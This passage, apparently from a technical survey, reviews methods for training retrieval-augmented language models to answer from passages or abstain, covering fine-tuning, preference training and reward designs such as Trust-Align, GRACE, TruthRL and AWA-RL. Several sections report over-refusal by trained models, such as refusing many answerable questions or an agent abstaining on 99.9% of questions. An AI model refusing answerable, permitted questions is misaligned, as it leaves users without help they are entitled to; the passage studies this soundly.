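where L is how many times more common such a context is among insufficient examples than among sufficient ones. Suppose one real question in ten has insufficient context, and a borderline case has L = 3. The true odds are 3 × 1/9, or a 25% chance that the context is insufficient. A model trained on an even split would put the chance at 75% and probably refuse. Clear cases have a very high or very low L, so the share hardly affects them. Better examples can therefore make the choice of share less critical, by helping the model tell the two kinds of context apart.

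An even split is still a reasonable start, because it gives the model plenty of practice at both answering and abstaining. The developer then has to correct for the real mix of questions. To do this, Rajpurkar and colleagues had each model estimate the chance that a question was unanswerable, and chose the cutoff for abstention on separate data. This worked slightly better than taking the model's most likely output. They suggest this may be because the training and test data had different shares of unanswerable questions.

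## Fine-tuning base and instruction-tuned models on grounded answers

The simplest way to use training examples is *supervised fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on replies that developers want it to imitate. Each example has a question q, a context C and a target reply y, which is either a grounded answer or a refusal.

### What the loss rewards

Training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower a loss, which for one example is

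L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | q, C, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the same next-token objective used in pretraining, except that usually only the target's tokens count toward the loss. A target token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the model gave it 0.1.

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the target's tokens. If the target is "1969", the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "1972", "I don't know" or "Bong was born in 1969", so it penalizes an invented answer no more than a harmless rewording.

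The formula also doesn't measure whether the context supports the target. If the targets contain facts that the passages lack, the model learns to add such facts. In a long answer, the key date may be one token among a hundred, with no more weight than a comma. The model also predicts each token from the target's earlier tokens rather than its own, so it gets no practice at stopping after it has begun an unsupported sentence. Reward-based training, by contrast, scores replies that the model writes itself.

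Inconsistent refusals in the training data cause a further problem. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between certain examples, but the target is an answer in some and a refusal in others. The loss is lowest when the model's probability of refusing equals the share of refusals among those examples. If that share is 20% and the system always picks the most likely reply, it will refuse only when no single answer has a probability above 20%.

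### Starting from a base model or an assistant

An instruction-tuned model already follows directions and sometimes declines to answer, so a few thousand examples may be enough to fine-tune it to give grounded answers. It may also have learned behavior that works poorly in RAG, such as giving wordy replies.

Cuconasu and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models without fine-tuning them for RAG. They tested both versions of four models on 2,889 questions from Natural Questions and 11,313 from TriviaQA, with one to ten Wikipedia passages per question. They prompted the models to extract the answer from a passage, or to reply "NO-RES" if no passage contained it. A reply counted as correct if it included the expected answer. The table gives the percentage correct on TriviaQA with five passages.

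| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no chat template | Instruction-tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.2 | 46.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.0 | 15.7 | 34.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0 | 57.0 | 54.4 |
| Falcon 7B | 45.6 | 38.4 | none exists |

Base models scored about 20% higher on average than instruction-tuned models across the experiments. Under this prompt, the only exception was Mistral on Natural Questions, where the instruction-tuned version without its template scored 2.5 points higher.

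Formatting accounts for part of the gap. On Natural Questions, the researchers cut replies off after 15 tokens, and an opening such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses more than half of them. Given five passages and its template, Llama 2 answered 0.45% of those questions correctly. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 wrote random text when it had no template and fewer than four passages. Some errors, though, were misreadings. Asked who played the Penguin in the *Batman* television series, the base version of Llama 2 correctly answered Burgess Meredith, while the chat version answered Danny DeVito, whom the same passage linked to the role in a film.

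The base models also gained from ignoring the instruction to reply "NO-RES". With one retrieved passage per TriviaQA question, the passage contained the answer only 39.2% of the time, yet the base version of Llama 2 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. At least 30% of its correct answers therefore came from questions whose passage did not contain the answer. When Cuconasu and colleagues removed the instruction, Llama 2's chat version rose from 46.1% to 55.1% without its template and from 18.1% to 41.1% with it, while the base version gained only one point. The base models still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

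The instruction-tuned models refused more often when the answer was missing, though not reliably. Llama 2's chat version, without its template, refused in such cases 30.2% of the time with one passage on TriviaQA. Llama 3's instruction-tuned version, also without a template, refused 45.2% of the time with five passages on Natural Questions and only 13.5% with eight.

These accuracy figures are therefore a poor reason to choose a base model for a system that has to keep to its passages. They also come from 4-bit versions of small, old models. And they don't show whether the base or the instruction-tuned model is better to fine-tune, since fine-tuning can change both the format of the replies and the rate of refusal. Finding that out would require training both models on the same examples, which none of the projects below did.

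A base model needs far more data than an instruction-tuned one, because fine-tuning has to supply everything that assistant training would have. In *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two base models built by their company, Pleias, with 350 million and about 1 billion parameters. They trained each for almost two passes over 3.1 million synthetic examples, or 9.5 billion tokens. Each target output contains an analysis of the question, a judgment of whether the sources are enough for a full answer, a partial one or none, and then an answer with short quotations from the sources.

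The Pleias-RAG models beat other models with fewer than 4 billion parameters on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two tests of multi-step questions, and were competitive with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The 350-million-parameter Pleias-RAG model at least partly answered 407 of the 864 questions that both larger models failed.

The models learned to refuse less well. About 5% of the examples, some 156,000, teach refusal, and Langlais and colleagues made them by replacing the original question with a random one unrelated to the sources. Abdumalikov and colleagues had found that such easy examples don't prepare a model for near-miss passages, and the same seems to have happened here. When asked who Magnus Carlsen's wife is, with sources about his life that never mention her, the model started recounting his biography instead of saying that the sources lacked the answer. The released models still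 tend to do this. Langlais and colleagues don't give a refusal rate with the example, so it is unclear how common the fault is.

Early versions of the project's models also learned the format of their training examples too literally. When every example had the same number of sources, the models handled shorter lists badly and could invent the missing sources. Langlais and colleagues fixed this by dropping sources at random. They accept that such intensive training makes a model less flexible, and they built these models only to answer from sources, not to serve as general assistants.

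### Learning to ignore unhelpful passages

Several projects have trained models to find the right passage among distractors. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, apparently the chat version, to answer questions about a fixed collection of documents. Each training example has a question, the passage that contains the answer and four distractors. The target response, written with help from GPT-4, contains step-by-step reasoning and quotes from the passage, followed by the answer.

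In some of the training examples, Zhang and colleagues leave out the passage with the answer but keep the answer as the target, so that the model memorizes facts about the collection. This is the opposite of training for abstention, because the model learns to answer when the passages don't contain the answer.

The table compares RAFT with the original model and with a model fine-tuned only on questions and answers. In the last three tests, the model must give the right programming call from software documentation.

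| Test | Llama 2, with passages | Tuned on answers alone, no passages | Tuned on answers alone, with passages | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 58.80 | 59.70 | 71.60 | 73.30 |
| HotpotQA | 0.03 | 6.38 | 4.41 | 35.28 |
| Hugging Face | 26.43 | 61.06 | 42.59 | 74.00 |
| Torch Hub | 8.60 | 84.94 | 82.80 | 84.95 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 43.06 | 86.56 | 60.29 | 86.86 |

RAFT scored highest on every test, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from better use of the retrieved passages. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, a model fine-tuned on the answers and tested without passages scored almost the same. On HotpotQA, the original model scored 0.03%, mostly because its answers were in the wrong style, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the improvement came from learning the expected style. GPT-3.5 with passages scored 41.5% on HotpotQA without this training.

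The step-by-step reasoning did help on HotpotQA, where RAFT scored 25.6% without it, but it also gives a model more room for unsupported claims. In one example that the paper presents as a success, the question is about a screenwriter of *Evolution* who also co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. RAFT correctly names David Weissman, but its explanation says Cage and Leoni starred in *Evolution*, while according to the passages they starred in *The Family Man*.

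Finetune-RAG trains Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which the paper loosely calls the "base model", on pairs of one true and one invented passage. Lee and colleagues updated the weights only 20 times, using 64 examples each time, or about one pass through the training data. Accuracy rose from 77% to 98% on about 165 test questions. GPT-4o graded the answers, and had also written the invented passages and the target answers. Marking off the passages with nested tags made little difference, with that version reaching 97%.

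Performance fell before it improved. After two updates, the version with tags had dropped from 78.8% to 52.7% correct, and its helpfulness score from 8.8 to 5.8 out of 10. Both measures later recovered and ended above where they began, so the early checkpoints were a poor guide to the final result.

SFR-RAG is a 9-billion-parameter model that Salesforce trained to extract facts, ignore distractors, cite sources and decline unanswerable questions. Salesforce's *Building Contextually Faithful RAG Applications with SFR-RAG* does not name the starting model or describe the training examples, but it does describe a modified chat template. The template gives retrieved text and the model's intermediate reasoning their own roles, separate from the assistant's reply. Developers can then choose which parts count toward the loss without picking them out of the reply.

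The model had the highest average score on a suite of seven question-answering tests that Salesforce assembled, and the best score on three of them. It also outscored the comparison models on FaithEval, which alters facts in the context, removes the answer or adds contradictions. The announcement doesn't include an over-refusal rate. A model that refuses too often could still score well when the answer is missing, but this model's high scores on answerable questions make over-refusal less likely.

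SFR-RAG also reports competitive results on general instruction following and on calling software functions. RAFT and Finetune-RAG report no comparable measurements. Lee and colleagues scored helpfulness, but only on replies to the kind of prompt used in training.

The omission matters because fine-tuning on a narrow task can weaken other abilities. *RAFT* (2026), an unrelated paper whose method has the same name, measured this effect for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on specialist subjects. In one subject, SmolLM3-3B's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 14.8%, while its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 31.2% to 25.5%. Llama 3.2 3B gained ten points in that subject and lost two on IFEval.

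Fine-tuning can make a model worse even at question answering. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model matched the expected answer on 3.7% of HotpotQA questions after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 13.0% for Llama 3 Instruct 8B. It also scored lower on the other three question sets. Developers should therefore run a general test and an ordinary RAG test before and after fine-tuning.

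### Training models to reply "I don't know"

Adding refusals to the training data does not guarantee that a model learns when to use them. In *Honest AI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe their entry in a competition run by Meta. The competition awarded one point for a perfect answer, half a point for an acceptable answer and zero for "I don't know", and deducted one point for a wrong answer. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the competition's roughly 2,700 sample questions, except for 250 kept for testing. They left the answers to comparison, false-premise and yes-or-no questions unchanged and replaced all other answers with "i don't know".

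The model came first on false-premise questions in one of the competition's tasks, with a score of 64.6%. Its overall score in the online evaluation was only 0.096, where a model that always declined to answer would score 0. Chen and colleagues then let an untuned Llama 3 8B Instruct answer film questions from retrieved passages. In their own test of 300 questions, this raised the score from 0.073 to 0.086, with about eight more correct answers and four more wrong ones.

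The passages did not affect which questions had a refusal as their training target. The model learned to decline certain types of question, so it would probably decline a simple factual question even when the prompt contained the answer. This made sense under the competition's scoring, but a model trained this way would be a poor document assistant.

Joren and colleagues came closer to tying refusals to the context, but the results were worse than without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct (version 0.3) separately for Musique and HotpotQA, using 2,000 examples for each. One version of the training data kept every original answer. A second replaced 400 randomly chosen answers with "I don't know". A third made the same replacement in 400 examples that Gemini had labeled as having insufficient context. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions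 and wrong answers.

| Version | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no passages | 6.6 / 29.8 / 63.6 | 32.0 / 7.6 / 60.4 |
| Untuned, with passages | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 |
| Tuned, no refusals | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6 | 43.4 / 0 / 56.6 |
| Tuned, 20% random refusals | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 | 41.6 / 0.8 / 57.6 |
| Tuned, 20% refusals on insufficient context | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 | 41.2 / 2.0 / 56.8 |

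On Musique, training on refusals cut abstentions from 11.8% to about 2% and raised wrong answers from 59.4% to about 75%. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA. According to the paper's introduction, fine-tuning can raise Mistral's abstention rate, but this is true only relative to the version trained without refusals. Choosing the refusals by context instead of at random added five abstentions in 500 questions on Musique and six on HotpotQA.

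The choice of which examples got refusals is probably part of the reason. About 1,120 of the 2,000 HotpotQA examples (56%) would have had insufficient context. Only 400 of those had a refusal as their target, so the other 720 trained the model to answer anyway. When neither the passages nor the model's memory contains the answer, the model can only lower the loss on such an example by guessing.

This cannot be the whole explanation. A model that had learned to recognize insufficient context would give "I don't know" a probability of about 36% when the context was insufficient, and would choose it whenever no other answer was more likely. With questions this hard, that should happen far more than 2% of the time. Mistral evidently did not learn to distinguish sufficient from insufficient context.

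The training method may have limited what the model could learn. Joren and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix, trains two thin matrices, and adds their scaled product to the frozen one. They set the rank, the width of the thin matrices, to 4. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA then trains about 33,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Honest AI used a rank of 64 and a learning rate 20 times as high, and trained for five passes over the data instead of one or two.

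But the adapter was large enough to change the model's behavior, since training it on data without refusals eliminated abstention completely. It may have had enough capacity to learn to always give a short answer, but not to learn to check up to 20 passages for a missing link. The prompt made that check harder by asking for only the answer, so the model had to decide whether to refuse without first writing out any reasoning.

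Joren and colleagues also found that results varied widely from one checkpoint to the next during training. They kept the checkpoint with the most correct answers. Because an abstention never counts as correct, this rule favors checkpoints that guess.

The experiment is good evidence against adding a few refusals to an ordinary question-answering dataset, but weaker evidence against supervised fine-tuning in general. T5-XL learned to abstain on nearly all of Abdumalikov and colleagues' test questions after training on SQuAD 2.0, where the target for unanswerable questions is consistently a refusal. Those tests were easier and did not measure over-refusal, so they aren't conclusive either. A useful next experiment would repeat the Mistral training with a refusal for every insufficient context, a larger adapter and a checkpoint rule that penalizes wrong answers.

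### "I don't know this" and "the passages don't say this"

A model can decline to answer because it does not know the answer or because the retrieved passages do not contain it. R-Tuning, a 2024 method, trains models to decline for the first reason. The developer asks the model a set of questions without passages and records which ones it gets wrong. The developer then trains the model to respond to those questions with a phrase such as "I don't know" and to the rest with their answers.

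A system limited to its documents needs to decline for the second reason. The two rules agree on some questions and not on others.

| Does the model know the answer? | Do the passages contain it? | Rule based on what the model knows | Rule based on the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Yes | No | Answer | Decline |
| No | Yes | Decline | Answer |
| No | No | Decline | Decline |

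The case in the third row is the most harmful in RAG, because the search is meant to supply facts the model doesn't know.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested R-Tuning on a model given passages. It compared R-Tuning with several versions of in-context fine-tuning, which includes passages in the training prompts and is the approach behind Finetune-RAG. In one version, all the passages were unhelpful, and the target was the answer if the model knew it and a refusal if it did not. Two others included helpful passages and always had the answer as the target. A fourth combined the first version's examples with ones that mixed helpful and unhelpful passages.

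The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B refused Chinese factual questions after each kind of training.

| Training | No passages | Ten unhelpful passages | One helpful, nine unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.0% | 71.7% | 7.0% |
| Unhelpful passages only | 10.3% | 42.3% | 23.0% |
| Helpful passages only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Helpful and unhelpful together | 0% | 0% | 0% |
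| Combined examples | 1.7% | 6.0% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that R-Tuning makes over-refusal worse. With ten unhelpful passages, the model's over-refusal rate was 35.5% before training, 67.8% after R-Tuning and 27.0% after training on unhelpful passages only. But they count a refusal as excessive if the model could have answered from memory. A system that must answer only from its passages should refuse every question when all ten are unhelpful, so for such a system R-Tuning's 71.7% refusal rate is the best result in this test.

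For the same system, a refusal in the last column is a mistake because a helpful passage is present. The untrained model refused none of these questions, while the R-Tuning model refused 7% and the model trained only on unhelpful passages refused 23%. Every trained version also made less use of the helpful passage, scoring between 59.1% and 72.3% on the paper's measure of this, compared with 73.8% for the untrained model. Zhou and colleagues explain that the trained models tend to ignore the helpful passage and refuse questions they can't answer without it.

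Including helpful passages in training removed these mistaken refusals, but also nearly all the correct ones. Even after training on the combined examples, which included refusals, the model declined only 6% of questions when no passage helped. As in the experiment with Mistral, the model seems to have learned mainly to answer because the mixture contained too few refusals.

For systems that may answer from memory, Zhou and colleagues also tried a check outside the model. It compares the model's uncertainty with and without passages to decide whether to rely on the model's memory, and allows refusal only if the answer seems unknown. With ten unhelpful passages, the untrained model's over-refusal rate was 77.0% under a simple uncertainty threshold and 28.2% with this check. The check would not suit a documents-only system, because the passages don't support the extra answers it allows.

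None of the versions in the study used the passage-based rule, under which a model should decline any question the passages don't cover, even if it can answer from memory. Training a model to follow that rule requires examples from all four rows of the table, with targets based only on the passages. The wording of the target can reinforce the rule by referring to the passages. "The passages don't give his birth year" is true even if the model can recall when Bong Joon-ho was born, but "I don't know" would then be false.

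The passage-based rule also takes less work to maintain. R-Tuning's targets depend on which questions a particular model got wrong, so a developer who switches models has to test the new model and rebuild the targets. Targets that depend only on the question and its passages stay correct for any model.

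## Training with preferences and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning makes a target reply more likely but doesn't show the model which replies to avoid. Preference training adds a bad reply to each example and teaches the model to favor the good one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Preference training and reinforcement learning can both penalize an invented answer directly, but what the model learns depends on how the developer judges replies.

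### Pairing good and bad answers

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduced Trust-Align, which trains models on about 19,000 pairs of replies built in four steps.

1. They collected about 10,000 questions from ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions with many answers) and ELI5 (questions that call for an explanation).
2. They found five useful documents for each question, then mixed relevant and irrelevant documents in different combinations. This gave about 70,000 sets of questions and documents. For unanswerable questions, they chose documents that resembled the supporting ones but lacked the answer.
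3. If the documents supported at least one expected claim, GPT-4 combined the expected claims and their citations into the good reply. Otherwise, the good reply was a refusal.
4. For the bad replies, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the original datasets and collected its mistakes. They found errors in 40,985 replies and kept roughly the worst half.

The model answered 13,067 questions it should have refused and refused 8,786 it should have answered. Other replies had wrong claims, unnecessary citations or citations that did not support the text.

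Trust-Align trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt x with good reply y⁺ and bad reply y⁻, the standard DPO loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy made before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the invented answer, the loss falls to 0.41 with β = 0.5.

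This loss measures only the gap in likelihood between the good and bad replies, so it can fall even when the good reply becomes less likely, as long as the bad reply's likelihood drops more. The bad replies also come from one old model, and a newer model may make different mistakes.

### What Trust-Align improved

Song and colleagues evaluate models with a Trust-Score, the average of three F1 scores, each of which balances precision against recall. The first covers the decision to answer or refuse. The second covers correct claims, and gives no credit for an expected claim that the documents don't support. The third covers citations.

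The table gives the Trust-Scores for Llama 3 8B. FRONT is an earlier method that trains models to cite their sources.

| Training | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 56.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 66.5 | 51.0 | 44.8 |
| Trust-Align | 69.2 | 55.0 | 44.9 |

Trust-Align beat FRONT and the other baselines in 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. FRONT's models rarely refused, and its Llama 3 8B answered at least 99% of the questions in each dataset. But supervised fine-tuning alone accounts for most of the improvement over FRONT in these results. Preference training improved citation scores in 25 of the 27 combinations and refusal scores in only 17. For Llama 3 8B, it slightly lowered refusal scores on all three datasets.

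The model needed examples of refusals to learn to abstain. When Song and colleagues removed every unanswerable question from the training data, Llama 3 8B answered all the ASQA questions, including the 36% it should have refused.

The Trust-Score can hide over-refusal. Before Trust-Align training, Llama 3 8B with two worked examples in its prompt answered only 1.5% of ASQA questions but scored 39.4, largely because its few answers had good citations. After training, the model answered 56.4% of ASQA questions, although 64.3% were answerable, so it must have refused at least 12% of the answerable ones. The same calculation gives at least 24% on QAMPARI and 25% on ELI5.

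The problem was worse on ExpertQA, a set of expert questions that Song and colleagues kept out of training. About 31% of these questions were answerable, judging by the score of a model that always answers. The trained Llama 3 8B answered 16.4% of the full set, so it refused at least 48% of the answerable questions. Its Trust-Score of 54.85 was still slightly higher than GPT-4's 54.69.

### GRACE's reward

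GRACE, a method from Zhao and colleagues, requires the model to decide explicitly in every response whether the evidence is sufficient. The model first writes a block in which it either quotes evidence or states that the evidence is insufficient and draws on its own knowledge. It then writes its answer in a separate block. The reward has three stages.

- A valid format earns 0.5. An invalid one earns 0, and scoring stops.
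- The correct choice of block earns another 1. After a wrong choice, scoring stops at 0.5.
- If the evidence is sufficient and the model chose the evidence block, it also earns a weighted sum of two overlap scores. One compares its quotation with the marked evidence, and the other compares its answer with the expected answer.

Both overlap scores use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If the evidence is insufficient, the response gets no extra reward for its content, so a lucky guess has no advantage.

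Suppose the passages name Bong Joon-ho as the director of *Parasite* but lack his birth year, and the model writes four responses. (GRACE uses eight.) Two correctly say that the evidence is insufficient and earn 1.5 each. A third presents 1972 as supported and earns 0.5. The fourth has an invalid format and earns 0. Training compares each reward r with the others in the group:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

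The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.65. The advantages are therefore about +0.96, +0.96, −0.58 and −1.35. Training makes every token in the first two responses more likely and every token in the other two less likely. To limit each update, it maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) A)

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. For a good response, the model gains nothing more once a token's probability has risen by 28%.

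If all eight responses correctly report a gap, they all earn 1.5, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The original algorithm replaces such groups, but Zhao and colleagues dropped that step because they expected their overlap scores to keep rewards varied. That expectation holds only for sufficient examples, because the rewards for insufficient ones can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.5.

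The reward also leans toward answering. Let s be the model's estimate of the chance that the evidence is sufficient, and K the overlap score it expects if so. Choosing the evidence block has a higher expected reward when

s > 1 / (2 + K)

With K = 1, the model should answer whenever s is above one-third. A developer of a legal or medical system could raise this threshold by increasing the reward for correctly reporting a gap.

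Other rewards can instead make models too cautious. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) points out that correct abstention takes one correct decision, whereas a rewarded answer requires the model both to accept the evidence and to answer correctly. The paper adds irrelevant passages to sufficient contexts so that the model learns to answer from imperfect evidence. GRACE reduces the problem by giving a point for recognizing sufficient evidence even if the answer is wrong.

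The overlap scores mattered most for quotations. On HotpotQA, when Zhao and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the evidence match fell from 70.4 to 21.8, while overall accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 80.4%. Giving the quotation and the answer equal weight cut correct abstentions from 66.2% to 56.4%.

GRACE doesn't reward the model for saying which fact is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse first and then name the missing information or ask a clarifying question. This would suit a system that can search again.

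### GRACE against its competitors

Zhao and colleagues tested GRACE on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, with three retrieved passages per question. QASPER had 1,200 answerable and 251 unanswerable questions, and HotpotQA had 296 and 204. One of the methods they compared with GRACE was ARENA, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward that doesn't account for missing evidence.

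Each cell gives the percentage of answerable questions answered correctly, the percentage of unanswerable questions declined, and the average of the two (balanced accuracy).

| Model | QASPER | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 78.8 / 42.2 / 60.5 | 89.5 / 60.8 / 75.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 62.3 / 67.3 / 64.8 | 84.1 / 44.1 / 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3 / 74.9 / 74.6 | 91.6 / 66.2 / 78.9 |
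| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 62.8 / 63.0 / 62.9 | 87.5 / 50.5 / 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | 70.1 / 74.5 / 72.3 | 88.9 / 44.6 / 66.7 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 33.7 / 88.5 / 61.1 | 24.3 / 86.8 / 55.5 |
| Trust-Align 8B | 9.7 / 97.6 / 53.6 | 22.6 / 88.7 / 55.7 |
| ARENA 8B | 69.2 / 0.4 / 34.8 | 87.8 / 0.0 / 43.9 |

Trust-Align 8B declined nearly everything on QASPER, and ARENA 8B almost never declined. GRACE on Qwen3-4B had the best balance on both datasets.

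The paper reports a balanced accuracy of 38.41% for Trust-Align 7B on QASPER, but the model's two columns average 61.06%, the figure in the table above. It makes a smaller error for DeepSeek-chat, reporting 69.57% instead of 70.72%. After these corrections, GRACE still ranks first, but Trust-Align 7B moves from well below the untrained Qwen3-4B to slightly above it.

GRACE raised Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy on QASPER only from 72.5% to 74.4%. The trained model declined 82 more unanswerable questions but answered 55 fewer answerable ones correctly, a net gain of 27 out of 1,451. At these rates, it is more accurate than the untrained model only if more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable. If wrong answers to unanswerable questions are especially harmful, GRACE can be worthwhile even when the share is lower.

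On HotpotQA, GRACE handled only six more answerable and 11 more unanswerable questions correctly, and this result comes from a single training run. Reinforcement learning did not always beat supervised fine-tuning on the same data. For Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, supervised fine-tuning had the higher balanced accuracy.

The prompts also differed. Zhao and colleagues kept each competitor's own prompt template, added the same three worked examples, including one refusal, and added an instruction to abstain if the template lacked one. The GRACE models used GRACE's prompt without examples, so part of their advantage over the untrained models may come from the prompt. Trust-Align was at a further disadvantage because it had trained models to write cited answers to other kinds of questions, but it also over-refused on ExpertQA, which suggests that the problem is real.

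Zhao and colleagues also count an answer as an abstention if the model labels it as coming from memory. If the birth-year passage is missing, a GRACE model can mark the evidence as insufficient and still answer "1969". Designers who allow labeled answers can show the user both the notice and the answer. If a system must answer only from documents, software can replace the answer with a refusal whenever the model uses the own-knowledge block.

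### Rewarding correct answers and abstention

GRACE needs training data with marked evidence. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward that needs only an answer key and a language model to grade replies. A correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This is the scoring rule from earlier with c = 1, so the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

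The middle value matters because training compares replies within a group. Suppose a group has one abstention and one wrong answer. If both earn −1, neither has an advantage and the model does not learn to prefer abstention. With the three-way reward, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the group instead has three correct answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is −1.73, and training discourages it.

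Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and Musique. The table shows average percentages for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 8.2 | 54.1 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 11.1 | 48.8 |
| Two-way reward | 52.2 | 0.1 | 47.7 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 | 36.8 | 18.8 |

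Training with TruthRL instead of the two-way reward lowered the share of correct answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. TruthRL is therefore the better choice if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the benefit of a correct one.

Rewarding abstention with +0.5 or −0.5 gave lower scores on CRAG than a reward of zero, but the CRAG score is correct answers minus wrong ones, so it also counts abstentions as zero. Raising the reward from zero to +0.5 lowered wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8% and correct answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. The more cautious model would be better if a wrong answer did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer did good.

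Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found that even a small fixed reward for abstaining can ruin training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. Without prior fine-tuning on examples of searching, the agent abstained on 99.9% of questions by the end of training.

A likely explanation is that training divides rewards by their standard deviation. If three replies are wrong and one abstains, the abstention's advantage is therefore +1.73 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. An untrained agent often fails, so it gets many strong signals to abstain before it has learned to search.

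Their method, AWA-RL, sets a different reward for each question. It starts with p, the share of attempts that an earlier version of the agent got right, and calculates

base reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

The developer chooses γ. At γ = 0.2, the reward is about 0.13 for a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 for one it gets right 5% of the time. The method treats any success rate below 5% as 5%, and it adjusts the reward during training if the agent refuses more or less often than expected.

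AWA-RL with γ = 0.2, applied to an agent already fine-tuned to search, raised selective accuracy from 55.9% to 66.2% but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed abstention reward of 0.2 did worse on both measures, at 64.9% and 48.8%. The researchers chose this value of γ as the best of several they tried, so its advantage may be smaller on new questions.

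### Do rewards teach a model to judge the evidence?

Chen and colleagues, who built the RINSE scorer, object that training on answer outcomes teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge instead of how to judge the passages. The model is rewarded for answering questions it knows and abstaining on those it doesn't, whatever the passages contain. Their examples are R-Tuning, Trust-Align, TruthRL and GRACE.

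The rewards for the *Parasite* question without the birth-year passage show where the objection applies. The table assumes a valid format for GRACE.

| Reply | TruthRL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| "1969," presented as supported | +1 | 0.5 |
| "1972," presented as supported | −1 | 0.5 |
| The passages don't give his birth year | 0 | 1.5 |
| "1969," labeled as the model's own knowledge | +1 | 1.5 |

The objection largely holds for TruthRL. Its reward favors abstention when the model's wrong answers outnumber its correct ones, and a correct answer from memory receives the same reward as one based on the retrieved passages. AWA-RL has the same limitation because its abstention reward depends on how often the agent succeeds.

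The passages still make a difference. A model is more likely to answer correctly when they contain the answer, so a model trained with TruthRL can learn to use them as a sign of whether it will be right. In the averages above, Llama abstained on 36.8% of questions with passages, compared with 48.5% for a version trained and tested without retrieval. TruthRL suits a system that may answer from memory, but for a system that must rely only on documents, the developer would have to reward an answer only when the passages support it.

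The objection does not apply to GRACE's reward, because the correct decision depends on which passages are present. The same question can have either label, so the model cannot determine which block to choose just from knowing the answer. Trust-Align also bases its refusals on whether the documents support an answer.

A model trained with GRACE could still learn something other than whether the passages contain enough to answer the question. GRACE's answer score would give full marks to a model that quotes the right sentence but takes the answer from memory. The model might also learn to recognize the kinds of passages that Zhao and colleagues used as replacements. Researchers could check for these problems by testing the model on invented facts, or by measuring whether it abstains less often when it can answer from memory. Zhao and colleagues report neither test.

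Chen and colleagues support their case with results on NeoQA, the dataset of invented news events. Four methods that use a generated answer to judge whether the evidence is sufficient scored between 0.503 and 0.520, where chance is 0.5. But these methods used a 1.5-billion-parameter model without abstention training, so the result does not show what GRACE or Trust-Align learned.

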